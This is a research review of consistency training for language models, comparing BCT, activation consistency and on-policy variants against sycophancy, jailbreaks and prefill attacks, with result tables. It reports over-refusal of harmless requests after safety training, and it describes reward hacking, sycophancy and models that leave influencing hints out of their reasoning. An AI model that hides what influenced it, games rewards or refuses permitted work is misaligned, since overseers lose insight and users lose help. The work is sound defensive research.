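*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied BCT to newer models and compared it with a method that acts inside the network. At every token position, a language model carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer takes the list as input and adds its output to it. If the list were the same for the prompts with and without the added text, that text would have little opportunity to affect the answer.

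They first tested this idea without any training. They recorded the residual stream on the plain prompt, then ran the altered prompt and overwrote its values with the recorded ones at every layer and prompt position, but not at the response positions. With this patching, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without it. Patching a single layer gave 65%.

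The remaining 14% is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. The model answers about 61% of these four-option questions correctly without a hint. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose the suggested one 13% of the time by chance. Patching every layer may therefore have removed nearly all of the hint's influence.

Activation consistency training, or ACT, trains the model to produce the patched state by itself. With h for the residual stream of the model in training and h₀ for that of the frozen original, the loss is

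L = average over layers l and positions t of ‖ hₗ,ₜ(altered prompt) − h₀,ₗ,ₜ(plain prompt) ‖²

FARE uses the same kind of loss for image encoders, but with copies generated by an adversarial attack. Irpan and colleagues matched only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable. If the added text comes last, the shared ending may be only a single end marker.

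### Results on Gemma and Gemini

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained on Chua and colleagues' question sets and tested on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They compared BCT and ACT with DPO and with ordinary fine-tuning on outdated answers. DPO makes the plain answer more likely and the model's current answer to the altered prompt less likely. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the outdated answers for the earlier study. The table gives the results for an open model and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger commercial one.

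| Training | Gemma 3 27B, avoids wrong suggestion | Gemma 3 27B, MMLU accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoids wrong suggestion | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Outdated answers | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| DPO | 72.5% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |

Both consistency methods improved Gemma's resistance to sycophancy by about 12 points without lowering its accuracy. Gemini had less room to improve. BCT raised its resistance by 3.2 points, ACT's gain was within statistical error, and both slightly lowered its accuracy. Training on the outdated answers did the most harm, lowering Gemini's accuracy by almost 24 points and making it more sycophantic.

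For refusals, Irpan and colleagues collected harmful requests and wrote several disguised versions of each. They kept the pairs in which the original model refused the plain request but complied with the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model. The outdated answers now came from the previous generation of the same model family. The next table gives the share of disguised harmful requests from the ClearHarm test set that still succeeded, and the share of harmless requests written to look suspicious that the model answered.

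| Training | Gemma 3 27B, harmful requests that succeed | Gemma 3 27B, harmless requests answered | Gemini 2.5 Flash, harmful requests that succeed | Gemini 2.5 Flash, harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 97.1% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Outdated answers | 6.1% | 69.9% | 11.2% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 5.6% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| BCT | 11.0% | 89.4% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 56.3% | 100.0% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

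BCT blocked far more attacks than ACT but made Gemini refuse a quarter of the harmless requests. There were only 105 of these requests, all chosen to be difficult, so the result is weak evidence about everyday use. Training on outdated answers did much less damage here, and it even did better than BCT on Gemini's harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the previous model generation was too recent to hold the new one back. Fresh answers still have another advantage because they follow the developer's current policy on what to refuse, while a stored dataset keeps training the model on the old policy.

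BCT and ACT seem to change the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the answers to the two prompts more similar but pushed their activations further apart, while ACT barely lowered the BCT loss. Using both on Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone.

### An influence that goes unmentioned

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and people who monitor a model want that reasoning to mention whatever influenced the answer. BCT can make this less likely. The recorded answers come from prompts without a hint, so they never mention one, and the model learns to leave hints out of its reasoning even if they still influence its answers.

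Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report, in their summary of *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* on the forum LessWrong, that models trained with BCT mention hints far less often, even when the hints still influence them. To address this, they use reinforcement learning to match only how often each outcome occurs. If a model chooses option B in 20% of its answers to the plain question and 60% of its answers to the hinted one, training rewards it for bringing the 60% down to 20% and does not constrain the rest of the response. On the benchmark of Chua and colleagues, this reduced bias at least as well as BCT and preserved most mentions of the hint.

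### Other internal targets and transfer between threats

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, matched two other parts of the network. Attention uses a set of weights that sum to one to determine how much each position draws on every earlier one. They compared these weights for the two prompts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which AugMix applies to class probabilities. Separately, they penalised the angle between the two prompts' hidden states in the MLP, the block in each layer that processes every position separately. On held-out sycophancy questions, both methods did better than BCT. Matching attention cut the excess of suggested wrong answers to about 2% of its original size, and matching MLP states cut it to 19%.

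They then tried all the methods on new problems, and the activation methods did worse. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply. BCT eliminated the effect of these attacks on harmful requests. The three activation methods had almost nothing to train on, probably because a language model processes text from left to right, so words placed after the prompt don't change the activations over the prompt.

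The activation methods also made one problem worse. Some Gemma models produce increasingly distressed text when a user repeatedly rejects their answers. In Gemma 3 27B, BCT reduced this behavior almost to zero, but matching any one of the residual stream, the attention weights or the MLP states made it more frequent than before training. Gautam and colleagues attribute the increase to the fact that these losses compare positions in the prompt, while the behavior develops over a series of responses.

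To study transfer, Gemma 3 27B was trained against one threat and tested against four. Lower is better in every column. The first column shows the share of the sycophantic excess that remains, the third shows a judge's rating of the model's frustration from 0 to 10, and the last shows how much a prefill raises compliance.

| Trained against | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Prefill effect |
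|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, matching MLP states | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration, with BCT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy and nearly removed frustration. It did not reduce jailbreaks, although BCT had worked well against the same test set when Irpan and colleagues tried it on the same model. Training against frustration raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response when the request is dangerous. The table covers one model, so the pattern may differ in others.

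### Training on the model's current answers

BCT records its target answers once, before training begins. The model therefore practises continuing good answers and gets no practice in recovering from a bad beginning. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write its own answer y to the altered prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, p₀, then reads the plain prompt and scores each token of that answer:

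δₜ = log p( yₜ | altered prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ) − log p₀( yₜ | plain prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

Training lowers the average of δ, which is the KL divergence from the altered prediction to the plain one. Suppose the original model answers A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1 on the plain prompt, and a hint changes these to 0.3 and 0.7. Writing B gives δ = ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95, and writing A gives ln(0.3/0.9) = −1.10. The average is 0.7 · 1.95 − 0.3 · 1.10 = 1.03, and it reaches zero when the hint no longer changes the probabilities.

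Across three models, the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion averaged 15.4% before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after the on-policy method. Han and colleagues also reversed the method to teach caution, giving the frozen model a relevant safety fact, such as that whole cherry tomatoes are a choking hazard for toddlers, while the model in training saw only the user's question. On questions from new subject areas, this approach worked better than fine-tuning on recorded answers for two of three models and equally well for the third.

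The on-policy method also did less damage to general ability, though it still did some. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, sycophancy training with recorded answers lowered scores on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following by 15 to 35 points, while the on-policy method stayed within about 7 points of the original. Jailbreak training with BCT reduced the same model to single-digit accuracy on all three tests, whereas the on-policy version kept a substantial part of its ability. The safety-fact training made a Llama model more reluctant to answer harmless questions, lowering its score on them from 0.89 to 0.81. Each on-policy step also takes more computation, because the model must write new answers and the frozen copy must score them.

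### Do these methods withstand attacks that adapt?

Most of the evidence comes from fixed sets of prompts. Irpan and colleagues tested some types of jailbreak that the training had not covered, but they did not search for weaknesses in the finished models. Gautam and colleagues also prepared their prefills in advance.

Han and colleagues did run an adaptive attack. They trained a second language model to write jailbreaks, rewarding it whenever the defended model gave a harmful answer, and trained a new attacker for each defended model. The attack succeeded on 97% of the held-out requests against undefended models, but on only about 1% against models trained with the on-policy method. The paper is inconsistent about BCT. Its abstract gives an average defence rate of 87%, while its results section reports that only 5% of attacks succeeded on average, with 12% on the weakest model. The on-policy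 method does better than BCT on either figure, but BCT still resists the attack much better than its use of fixed answers would suggest.

Some of that resistance may be worthless, because a model can resist attacks simply by being unable to answer much of anything. On gpt-oss-20b, BCT did about as well as the on-policy method under attack, but this is the model whose accuracy had collapsed, and it also refused many more harmless requests.

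The attacker was a model with seven billion parameters that trained for a fixed number of rounds, so a stronger model, or one trained for longer, might find more attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* tests BCT and ACT on five reasoning models as defences against instructions hidden in the text a model processes. In these tests, ACT was competitive with other training-based defences.

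None of the training methods searches for the worst altered prompt as the model changes. Irpan and colleagues selected disguised prompts that had fooled the original model, and Han and colleagues used jailbreaks from public collections, but both then kept their prompts fixed. The on-policy method updates the answers during training but not the prompts. In image classification, most of the gain in robustness came from choosing altered copies of images to fool the current network.

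### When the plain answer is wrong

The training target is the model's own response to the plain prompt, so it can be wrong. Irpan and colleagues could discard requests that the original model did not refuse, but their sycophancy training keeps questions that the model gets wrong, and BCT then teaches it to repeat those errors. Chua and colleagues choose the hinted option at random, so the user is sometimes right when the model is wrong, and the training pushes the model to keep its wrong answer. The same thing happens in TRADES when the model labels a perturbed picture correctly but mislabels the clean one.

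Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied models with worse faults than the occasional wrong answer. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. The faults were:

- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored
- emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice leads to broadly harmful behaviour
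- spurious correlation, here treating any mention of a restaurant's ambience as a sign of a good review
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong arithmetic

The table gives the average change in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points, over 20 runs for each entry.

| Fault | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | −13.2 | +9.5 |
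| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The increase in sycophancy is clear for ACT, which reduced sycophancy in only two of 20 runs, but less certain for BCT, which reduced it in seven. Africa and Mani propose that consistency training weakens faults that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthens those that take the same form everywhere. In support, they found that two models of different sizes gave much more varied outputs on the reward-hacking prompts than on the sycophancy prompts, where the answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise.

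This seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the same two methods. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so even the answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic. That cannot fully explain the difference, because their example of a plain prompt asks for a calculation and states no opinion to agree with. Their version of BCT also compares full probability distributions where the endings of the two sequences overlap, whereas the original trains on a sampled answer.

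The effect of consistency training depends heavily on the starting model. In one paper's comparison of Llama 3.1 models, it raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base models, which have learned only to predict text, and lowered it by 0.2 points in versions already trained to be helpful assistants. The paper recommends removing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and repeating safety tests afterwards. Separate evidence supports repeating the tests. Scores for complying with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113, including runs in which the original fault had become rarer.

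### Consistency as a general goal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, defend consistency as a principle for training language models in general. Their main argument is that some faults are invisible in any single answer. A reply that agrees with the user may look reasonable, and the problem appears only when the same model tells another user the opposite. They write a consistency rule as a score φ, which is −1 if two prompts stand in a chosen relation and the answers do not stand in the matching one, and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises

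ordinary objective + λ · average of φ

The rule that equivalent questions should get equivalent answers applies to sycophancy. Other rules require answers to differ. For example, a model should not call two contradictory statements both true. A model that answers "true" to everything satisfies the first rule but breaks the second, so adding rules like the second excludes some of the useless solutions that a plain stability penalty permits.

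But a badly chosen rule can penalise correct answers. Pres and colleagues' rule for contradictory statements requires a model to judge one true and the other false. If a meeting is on Wednesday, "it is on Monday" and "it is on Tuesday" contradict each other but are both false, so a model that correctly rejects both would break the rule.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also satisfy the rules by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and they recommend keeping a separate objective for helpfulness. They cite Africa and Mani's finding on sycophancy and do not argue for perfect consistency. The two papers are therefore closer on the use of the method than their titles suggest, and they differ mainly over the default. Pres and colleagues see consistency as an under-used source of training signal, while Africa and Mani want developers to treat training for it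 as a change to the model's values that needs its own safety tests. The results on base and assistant models favour Africa and Mani's more cautious view, since the same procedure was harmful or harmless depending on what the model had learned before.

Pres and colleagues also discuss a more speculative objection, that strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when people are testing it. They reply that a model whose descriptions of itself match its behaviour is easier to audit. *Self-CTRL* (2026) puts that part of their programme into practice by training models to make their stated rules and actions agree. When the training adjusted the rules, a separate auditing model's success in predicting refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When it adjusted the behaviour instead, failures on HarmBench, a set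 of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, with little increase in refusals of harmless prompts.

All these methods still require someone to decide which differences between prompts should matter. "I think the answer is B" should not change the answer to an exam question, but "I am allergic to nuts" should change a recipe. A model trained only on additions it should ignore gets no examples of additions that should change its response. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much, and *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports the same problem.
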